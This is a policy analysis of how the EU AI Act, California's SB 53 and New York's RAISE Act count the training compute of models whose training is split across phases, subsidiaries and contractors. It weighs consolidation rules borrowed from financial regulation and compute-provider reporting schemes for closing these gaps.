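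The size of a site is a poor guide to who uses its chips and for what. The El Paso campus will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt, enough for several training runs of more than 100 megawatts each, but Meta plans to use it for its core business as well as for AI models. The user of a set of chips can also change. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but that amount may shrink if the provider sells the capacity to other customers.

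A regulator can at least use financial filings to work out where to direct its questions. Meta's filings give the state where the Hyperion data centre is located and the tenant that will occupy it. CoreWeave's are less helpful because the published versions of two recent loan agreements omit the customers' names.

The known purpose of these vehicles is financing. Meta cited access to capital, speed and flexibility, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) likewise presents the vehicles as a way to raise enormous sums with less effect on a company's financial health. There is no evidence that Meta or its partners created them to avoid AI rules. They would also be a poor means of avoidance where the law places the duty on a model's developer, since Meta performs the same number of operations whether it owns or rents the building. The separation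 would matter more under a law that counted each site or legal entity separately.

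## How current AI laws count the compute of a divided training run

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to add together the parts of a training run wherever they took place, and the European Commission counts nearly all the compute that improved the model, whoever performed it. California's law, SB 53, counts the total compute across successive phases of training. It leaves open whether to include compute used to generate synthetic training data, and whether to combine a parent company's compute with its subsidiary's. New York's law largely follows California's.

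### The EU's cumulative count

The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, this total includes computation used for activities intended to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (artificial training data, usually produced by another model).

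The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

The guidelines also prevent a developer from treating each phase as a new model. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the developer later does to it, or has others do on the developer's behalf, counts as part of the same model. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies.

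A developer must estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, the Commission expects the developer to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, including after release. A developer might dispute the need to monitor after release, because the recital refers to activities "prior to deployment". On that reading, reinforcement learning after release would not push a model over the threshold.

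The guidelines offer two ways to estimate compute. One uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed used. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. The formula has no term for where the chips are or who owns them.

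The other method, which applies to a common type of large language model, estimates training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 when the true total is almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This makes the bright-line test less precise than it might seem, although the developer must document its assumptions.

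### What the EU count includes and leaves out

The guidelines list several kinds of computing that a developer must include when checking a model against the 10^25 threshold, and several that it may leave out:

| Computing used to | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-train, fine-tune or otherwise update the model | Yes |
| Generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
| Train other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
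| Generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Train a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Train auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Test the model without improving it | No |
| Run experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

A model's weights are the parameter values it has learned. A rule that counts the compute behind borrowed weights covers the earlier example of a model trained in phases of 60, 40 and 30 units, because each phase starts from the weights that the previous one produced. It also covers copies that developers train side by side and then merge.

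For private synthetic data, the developer must count the compute used to generate the samples it discards as well as those it trains on. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all 100 to find those 10.

The European Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. As a result, the same data can add either 3 × 10^25 FLOP or nothing to the total, depending on whether it is publicly accessible.

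In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, the parent. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generating private outputs for the new model takes 1 × 10^24, and training the new model on them takes 4 × 10^24. The developer apparently has to count the compute used to generate the outputs, as synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the parent, so the new model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. If the developer had instead started from the parent's weights and trained further with 4 × 10^24, the total would have been 5.4 × 10^25.

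Both new models benefit from the parent's training, but the parent's compute counts toward only one. The bank capital rules of the 1990s had a similar weakness. They required different amounts of capital for nearly the same risk, depending on whether a bank had sold the loans or guaranteed them. There is still a reasonable case for the exclusion, because if developers had to count the parent's compute in full, a tiny model for a phone could face the duties meant for the most advanced models merely because it had learned from one of them.

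The guidelines are less clear about a company that distils its own large model into a smaller one. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a company's later work on a model as part of that model. If distillation counts as such work, the small version shares the large one's legal status. But the list of exclusions suggests that the small version is a separate model with its own, much lower compute total.

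### Who is responsible when several companies take part

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If company A has company B build a model and then releases it, A is the provider, so using a legally separate contractor does not split the total training compute.

When a consortium builds a model, the European Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but might choose the consortium itself, depending on the case. Who counts as the provider could be a question for groups that train a model together over the internet, as the INTELLECT-1 team did.

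Different rules apply to an independent company that modifies somebody else's model. Under the Commission's indicative limit, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission set this limit because it did not want every small modification to make a company responsible for the whole model.

If a company modifying a model does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the company uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model already subject to the stricter duties, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that becomes the provider of a modified version of such a model also takes on those duties.

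The limit is relative because changing a large model takes more computing than making a similar change to a small one. But it can produce surprising results in combination with the fixed threshold:

| Original model | Modification | Share of original | Combined total | Does the modifier become the provider? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
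| 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 44% | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

In the first row, the modification alone uses nearly twice the compute that would bring a new model under the presumption, but the modifier does not become a provider. The original developer remains responsible for its own model. In the second row, the original developer used less than 10^25 FLOP and the modifier stayed below the one-third threshold, so neither has the stricter duties, even though the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP.

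These results follow from the one-third limit, which is only an indicative criterion. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, so the European Commission could reach a different conclusion in a particular case. The Commission does not explain whether a company that modifies the same model several times must add up the compute of its modifications before comparing it with the limit.

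The more lenient one-third rule also applies only to a modifier that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Otherwise, the developer must use the full cumulative count. The Commission applies this substance test case by case, and control of the model's weights may be an important factor. For example, a customer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service may never hold the weights.

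The Commission can also bring a model under the stricter duties when its total training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safeguards it has added.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

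### California's count and the missing affiliates

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That threshold is ten times as high as the EU's.

The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model because the total exceeds 10^26, although neither phase does so alone.

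A "frontier developer" must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A "large" frontier developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks it finds in its internal use of frontier models.

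Under the law, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A company therefore cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use enough computing to meet the threshold. It does not mention affiliates. If a parent and its subsidiary are two persons and each uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither has itself used more than 10^26.

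There are reasonable arguments for and against combining a parent's compute with its subsidiary's. The legislature defined affiliates and applied the term to revenue in the same section, so a court might infer that it deliberately left them out of the compute test. But a company can use computing through others, as when it rents a cloud provider's machines, so a parent that plans, funds and directs its subsidiary's training could be said to have used that computing too. Combining the compute fits the law's purpose better, since the legislature wanted to track the most advanced models, but counting it separately is closer to the law's wording.

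Counting by person helps small companies. Suppose a start-up takes a public model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23. The result is probably a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But the start-up did only a tiny part of that computing, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

SB 53 also does not mention synthetic data. The items it lists, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, all change the model, whereas producing data in advance does not. That favours leaving out the compute used to produce the data. But under the law the count "shall include" the listed items, which does not rule out including others. A regulator could argue that compute used to generate data specifically for training a model was used to train that model.

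The distinction can be artificial. During reinforcement learning, a model typically produces many answers and learns from their scores, and the compute used to produce those answers is part of the reinforcement learning. If a contractor uses another model to produce the answers beforehand, the same amount of compute may not count.

California's law also doesn't explain how to treat distillation, merged models or errors in estimates, all of which the EU guidelines address. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A California Assembly analysis describes the department's role as advising the legislature.

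California may also come to rely less on the threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. These were still proposals at the start of December.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act initially treated distillation differently. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million.

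Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test for large developers. They also set a start date of 1 January 2027, so the Act's duties did not yet apply at the beginning of December 2026.

The two states' laws still differ in some ways. For example, New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. But both laws place obligations only on developers, not on the companies that supply them with computing. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank.

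CSIS traces the state thresholds of 10^26 operations to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above that amount. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No federal reporting duty based on training compute seems to have replaced it by early December 2026. The Governor of California describes the federal approach as mainly voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for federal safety legislation, and the debate included a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that this threshold would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

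### One model trained by three companies

A hypothetical example shows how much the open questions matter. A subsidiary pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and an independent contractor uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to produce synthetic data for it. The parent company then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and releases the model under its own name. Together, the three steps use 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

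| Law and reading | What is added | Total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| EU, synthetic data is private | All three parts | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| EU, synthetic data is public | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes |
| California, companies combined and data counted | All three parts | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| California, companies combined but data left out | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^26 | No |
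| California, each company counted separately | Nothing; the largest part stands alone | 6 × 10^25 | No |

The pre-training alone uses six times the EU's compute threshold, so the presumption applies however the other parts are counted. If the subsidiary and contractor worked on the parent's behalf, the parent is the provider under EU law.

The parent might instead argue that its subsidiary was the original provider and that it only modified the finished model. It would still have the duties. Even if all the contractor's data went into the subsidiary's work, the original total would be 9 × 10^25. The parent's reinforcement learning used 4 × 10^25, which is more than a third of that total (3 × 10^25), so the parent would become the provider of the modified model.

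In California, the developer is covered only if the law both combines the companies and counts the synthetic data. Combining the parent with its subsidiary gives a total of exactly 10^26, and the law applies only above that amount. A real estimate would not be so exact, and a regulator would have good reason to examine a developer that reported a total right at the threshold. The example still shows that adding the word "affiliates" to the compute test would not settle every case, because an independent contractor is not an affiliate.

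If the companies are counted separately, the revenue of the parent's group makes no difference. California adds affiliates' revenue only to decide whether a frontier developer is a large frontier developer, and on this reading none of the companies is a frontier developer.

The result in New York should be much the same, because the state's amended definitions closely follow California's. The federal order, now revoked, would have required the companies to report the run only if the run's compute reached 10^26 operations under the order's own counting rules.

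The EU's counting rules matter more for a smaller model. If each part in the example were a tenth as large, the subsidiary would use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the contractor 3 × 10^24 and the parent 4 × 10^24. No part would exceed 10^25, but if the synthetic data were private, all three would count and the presumption would apply to their total of 1.3 × 10^25. If the data were public, the contractor's compute would not count, and the presumption would not apply because the total would be exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. California's law would not cover the smaller model on any reading.

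### Falling below a threshold through efficiency

A developer can also fall below a threshold without dividing a run, by training an equally capable model with less compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

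The figures include reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, according to a clarification reported in a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so they cover the phases that California explicitly counts. The post does not mention synthetic data, which could raise some totals if California counted it.

Kaplan's statement also casts doubt on Sacks's comparison from a few days earlier. If many advanced models take less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below their totals, not a factor of a hundred. The largest models may still be closer to Sacks's figure, since Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, not all.

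Suppose a company needs 1.3 × 10^26 operations to reach some level of capability, and better methods then halve that to 6.5 × 10^25. The new model is as capable and potentially as dangerous as the old one, but it falls below California's threshold. An aggregation rule cannot change that, because there is no uncounted compute to add. The model would stay above the EU threshold until efficiency had improved thirteenfold over the original methods.

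Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. This holds for developers using the same methods at the same time, but not from one year to the next if methods improve quickly. Kaplan credits improved algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

A developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, even if its other models fall below that threshold. However, its main duties concern only its frontier models, so it need not publish the required report when it releases a model below the threshold, however capable. It may still publish one voluntarily, and the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required them.

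backslashN worries that more efficient training undermines proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply in the same thread points out that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need. The commenter guesses that one leading Claude model may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods introduced in 2026 are about three times as efficient. An equally capable model would then need about 10^26, which is right at California's threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how quickly a fixed number could lose its intended coverage.

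The EU has more ways to respond than California. The Commission can change the threshold or add other measures, such as test results, without new legislation, and it can designate an especially capable model that falls below 10^25. The capability standard behind the presumption also changes as the most advanced models improve. California's Department of Technology can recommend a lower threshold or a different measure, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

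## What a consolidation rule for training runs would need

A legislature that wanted to count a divided training run as one could adapt any of four rules from finance:

- An affiliate rule would add up the compute of companies under common control, as accountants combine a parent with its subsidiaries.
- A direction rule would add up all the compute that one party directs for a model it will control or profit from. It resembles the 2009 accounting test of power and a significant stake.
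- A connected-parts power would let a regulator treat linked pieces of work as one run, much as US bank supervisors can treat a vehicle as if the bank had consolidated it.
- A whole-firm trigger would apply to any firm with enough total compute or research spending, whatever went into each model. It would be a backstop, like the leverage ratio.

These rules give different results for the model built by three companies. California's threshold is 100 units, where one unit is 10^24 operations. A subsidiary pre-trains the model with 60 units, an independent contractor uses 30 to produce training data, and the parent uses 40 for reinforcement learning and releases the model.

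| Rule | Units counted | Above 100? |
|---|---:|---|
| Affiliate rule | 100 | No |
| Direction rule | 130 | Yes, if the parent ordered the data |
| Connected-parts power | 130 | Yes, if the regulator finds the links and acts |
| Whole-firm trigger | All the group's compute or spending | Depends on the firm, not the model |

### What goes into the sum

Any rule that adds up the compute behind a model must specify what counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes some of the difficult cases. Training runs often fail partway, and developers restart them from a saved copy. If a run needs 90 units of compute and the developer has to repeat 15 of them, the total is 90 or 105, depending on whether the repeated work counts. If a released model keeps learning from its users, its total keeps growing.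 And if a large model discovers a better design for a smaller one, a regulator must decide whether any of the large model's compute counts toward the smaller one's total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer these questions, but they expect states to give different answers and developers to exploit those answers to stay just below a threshold. The EU's guidelines show that one regulator can settle many of these questions, though doing so took a long list and a 30 per cent margin of error.

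Counting all the compute connected with a model would not avoid the problem. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as training it. A model trained with 40 units of compute could therefore take 80 to 160 units to develop, and whether the law applied would depend on how much the developer experimented.

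### Adding up affiliates

California could adopt the affiliate rule with a short amendment, because its law already defines affiliates and adds up their revenue. The rule would stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by passing a model among three subsidiaries that used 60, 40 and 30 units. It would still not cover the contractor, because no company in the group owns it.

The rule would have to combine compute only when it went into the same model. Otherwise, a holding company whose two laboratories separately trained models with 60 and 50 units of compute would exceed the threshold, even though neither model used more than 60.

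A consolidation rule would also need to define control. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the US government used majority ownership as a bright-line test in 2025, when it extended export restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese firms. If a training rule used the same test, a developer could own 49 per cent of a laboratory, make all its decisions and stay outside the rule. Accountants faced the same problem with the "non-subsidiary subsidiaries" that McBarnet's interviewees described.

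Egan and Heim point to US anti-money-laundering rules as a better model. Those rules define a company's beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of it or exercises substantial control over it. A developer with a 20 per cent stake would fall below the ownership threshold, but the regulator could still treat it as a beneficial owner by showing that it had substantial control.

Rules about affiliates can also provoke retaliation from other governments. China restricted rare earth exports in response to the 2025 extension and US tariffs, and the two governments then suspended their measures in a one-year truce. A duty to publish safety reports would probably meet less resistance than a ban on buying chips, but it would still depend on records that foreign affiliates keep.

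### Following direction and benefit

The direction rule includes the contractor because the parent ordered the data for a model it will own and sell. EU law already comes close to this rule by treating a company that commissions a model as its provider.

Under the 2003 rule, banks avoided consolidating conduits by selling the larger share of a small average loss. If a training rule applied to whoever received most of a model's profits, a developer could avoid it in a similar way, by selling 60 per cent of the profits to passive investors while keeping control of every decision. The sale would make no difference if the rule required only that the developer direct the training and hold a potentially significant stake.

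The rule should also cover a party that can take over the model later. Suppose an outside laboratory trains a model at its own expense, following the parent's plan, and the parent has the right to buy the weights at a fixed price. The parent will exercise that right if the model turns out well, so the compute should count toward the parent's total from the start. If the two companies have only an informal understanding, the regulator faces a version of step-in risk and has to judge from their past behavior whether the parent is likely to take over the model.

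The direction rule would not cover all divided work. If the contractor had made its data a year earlier and sold it to ten developers, the parent would not have directed that compute, and the total would fall back to 100. The EU would still count the data unless it was publicly accessible.

Joint projects are a harder case. If two laboratories each contribute 65 units and must agree on every important decision, neither directs the run alone. Under accounting standards, neither would count as controlling it, but a training rule need not follow them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating "related entities acting in concert", which would make the two laboratories share responsibility for a model trained with 130 units.

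The rule could wrongly treat customers as developers. A bank that commissions a model for its own use pays for the work and benefits from it, but may have no say in how the developer trains the model. To avoid this, the rule could define direction as deciding how training proceeds and what happens to the weights. A hospital that paid for 1 unit of changes to a public model trained with 120 units would have directed only that 1 unit.

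### Letting a regulator join the parts

A power to treat connected parts of a training run as one would cover arrangements that the legislature did not foresee. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that US law already has several similar powers. Courts can hold a company's owners responsible for its debts, and bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law sometimes treats several firms as a single employer, and banking regulators have tests of common control.

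Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these techniques to work even better in AI, because few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier and it would be obvious if one of them tried to divide itself. This is convincing for a parent and its subsidiary, but less so for the contractor, because developers routinely buy data from independent suppliers. Each of the three contracts in Enron's circular commodity trades also looked ordinary on its own until somebody examined them together.

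Cash reporting is another precedent. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that developers might split large computing projects in the same way, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring".

A rule for counting a training run's compute should apply whatever the developer's purpose, because a run spread over several data centres still produces one model. The crime of structuring, by contrast, depends on the customer's purpose. The developer's purpose could instead determine the penalty. A developer that split a run to get enough electricity would have to report the total compute, and one that split it to avoid detection would also pay a fine.

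Greenspan's safety-valve argument is hard to apply to a developer that split a run to escape duties that were unnecessary for its harmless model. The regulator could not know that the model was harmless without the tests those duties require.

The main cost of a connected-parts power is uncertainty. US bank regulators adopted theirs in 2010 without saying when they would use it. An AI regulator could publish the signs it would look for:

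- one part of the work starts from weights that another part produced
- one party pays for or plans several parts
- a part has little value except to the finished model.

In the example, the parent's reinforcement learning starts from its subsidiary's weights, so those two parts clearly belong together. The contractor's data would count with them if the parent paid for it and nobody else could use it. The case for counting it would be weaker if the contractor also sold it to other developers. A developer in doubt could ask for a ruling before training, much as euro-area banks notify the ECB before a risk transfer.

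Such rulings require expertise that governments may lack. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation's staff might recognise a divided run more quickly than an agency would. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body, and somebody would still have to decide which companies had to join.

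### Regulating the whole firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They argue that companies' spending changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often.

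A company-level law can also cover dangers unrelated to any one model's size, such as poor protection of secret training methods or sabotage by an employee. The company could report regularly on new capabilities in all its systems, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model had become a new one.

This approach also helps regulate efficient training, which no aggregation rule can address. A firm that spends $2 billion a year is still subject to the law even if better methods let it train each model with 50 units.

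In the three-company example, whether the law applies depends on how much the parent's group spends, not on the model. If the group spends $3 billion a year, the law applies with or without the contractor's 30 units. If it spends $600 million, the law does not apply, even though the model took 130 units. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

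A trigger based on research spending would still need a rule that consolidates affiliates, because a firm that spends $1.2 billion could divide its research between two companies that spend $600 million each. If the trigger used yearly compute instead, a developer could start a 130-unit run in July and finish it the following June, with 65 units in each calendar year.

A company-level trigger can also cover the wrong firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state working group, warns that such a trigger might include huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording reduces that risk because it counts only research on general-purpose models. But a firm would then have to separate that research from its other work, and could influence what counted.

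A trigger based on total compute would be broader still. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to companies that may never train an advanced model. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count inference compute. If it did, a company could exceed the limit by running a popular chatbot.

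The working group concluded that regulators should not use training compute alone, although it may still be the best measure of its kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Splitting a run would not help a developer avoid that definition, because the finished model would perform equally well. But nobody can measure a model's performance before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous properties triggered a law, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

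They also describe a compromise in which a developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations has duties covering all its activities. This would fill a gap in California's law, whose main duties concern only the models above that threshold. It would also make the counting rule more important, because a developer that kept every model below the threshold on paper would avoid all of these duties.

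CSIS found that existing state and international frameworks largely agree on what developers should do but differ on what to govern.

### Who could see all the parts

None of these rules works unless somebody knows that the parts exist. Egan and Heim would make cloud companies check who their largest customers are, as banks must. A cloud company already records chip-hours for billing and can convert them into an approximate number of operations without looking at the customer's data. It could flag a customer at 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold and complete the identity checks before the customer reached it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) develops the same idea, which it calls "compute accounting", partly to catch customers who spread training over several providers or accounts.

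One provider's records are not enough for that. Egan and Heim therefore want cloud companies to share information, but US competition law may restrict sharing between rivals. They suggest official guidance or a statutory protection, and note that US antitrust agencies have said that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise concerns. Cryptographic methods could let two providers identify their common customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

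Suppose the subsidiary and the contractor rent from different cloud companies and the parent uses its own chips. The subsidiary's 60 units would trigger the 50 per cent warning, and the identity check would reveal its parent. The contractor's 30 units would trigger nothing, and the two providers would find no match even if they compared their customers' owners. No cloud company would have a record of the parent's 40 units. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to keep similar records of their own computing.

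Provider records are therefore a useful check on a developer's report, but they cannot replace it. The document that connects the contractor to the model is its contract with the parent, which a regulator could demand from either party.

In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was not keeping up with the risk of compute structuring. Tan reports that by May 2026 the US House of Representatives had passed a bill that would let the government apply export controls to remote computing and require cloud companies to verify their users. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Tan warns that customers can hide behind anonymous shell companies, and that the agency responsible is already struggling to enforce its controls on hardware.

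The Chinese start-up INF Tech legally rented remote access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tan considers that enough chips to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train one from scratch. However, a regulator who saw only that rental could not tell whether INF Tech had others.

The banking precedent also shows that a reporting duty may have little effect until somebody enforces it. US regulators neglected the cash-reporting rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

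Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because most customers would be either far below the threshold or far above it. That was reasonable in 2023 but is less certain now. Training some of the most capable models takes roughly the threshold amount of compute, so more developers may be close enough to it for the counting rules to matter.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this kind of regulation has the wrong target. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that AI is a set of applications that grew out of ordinary computing, rather than a distinct technology, and that a state could govern it only by controlling data, chips, networks and software together. He thinks such plans are either unworkable or would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, and would harm free expression and competition. In *It's Just Distributed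 Computing*, he describes governing AI as "total control of distributed computing" and recommends regulating particular applications instead.

Attempts to catch every divided run do tend in that direction. A regulator that starts with affiliates soon needs to know about contractors, then cloud records, then privately owned chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes where this could end. He wants governments to keep the option of prohibiting dangerous training. His proposed regime would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict some research. He lists training spread over many sites among the developments that could weaken the regime, and one response he considers is having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. The regime would at least partly cover three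 of Mueller's four elements.

But a government needs that much control only if it must be nearly certain that nobody is training a forbidden model. Barnett himself says comprehensive monitoring may not be relevant to systems based on legal liability or companies' own safety reports. The laws in California and the EU mainly require known companies to assess and disclose risks. Bank supervisors likewise consolidated conduits without controlling everyone who lent money.

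Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulating applications would be less intrusive. They argue that a bill Texas considered in 2025 might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Some dangers also arise during training, before there is any application to regulate, and a model's users may be unable to detect them.

Mueller's objection remains strong against any claim that a consolidation rule could stop a determined and secretive developer. Such a developer would not report the run, and a rule for adding up reported parts would not reveal it.

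### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Financial accounts are easier to check than compute totals. Most entries in a company's books have a counterpart in another company's, and an auditor can compare the two. Anyone with both Barclays' and Enron's records could have seen that the two companies classified Chewco's money differently. A developer's records of rented chips can similarly be checked against the cloud company's bill, but a developer that uses its own chips has no counterparty. Even the bill lists only chip-hours, not how many operations went into a particular model.

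Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Chips that securely count their own operations could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, a total of five and a half to eight years.

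Compute is easier to check than most things about AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising areas for verification, since even developers find it hard to verify many properties of their own models. Outside auditors could also use ordinary business records, such as the parent's accounts, which would show what it paid the contractor. An auditor could then ask what the payment bought, though Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows that an auditor with the right documents may still fail to ask.

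Another difference is that losses may never reveal who built a model. When investors ran on the conduits in 2007, it soon became clear which bank stood behind each one. But if criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss, which may not appear in the developer's accounts at all. The hospital might sue, but it would first have to find out which model the criminals had used and who had built it. If the developer was a subsidiary with little money, the hospital would also have to persuade a court to hold the parent responsible.

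The danger from an AI training run falls mainly on people other than the developer's shareholders, so a direction rule for AI has to depend on who makes the decisions and who benefits. It cannot depend on who will bear the losses, as the accounting test partly does. Investors are also less likely to help. Chen found that shareholders valued banks less when their conduits exposed them to sudden losses, but an AI developer's shareholders have less reason to investigate a danger they mostly won't bear.

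The incentive to divide may also be weaker in AI. A bank could move loans to a conduit without making them less profitable. Kryś and colleagues report that models trained across scattered sites have so far performed worse than others of similar size, but are unsure how much of the gap will last. This performance gap discourages only physical division, since a developer can move a model from one subsidiary to another without moving the chips, for little more than legal fees.

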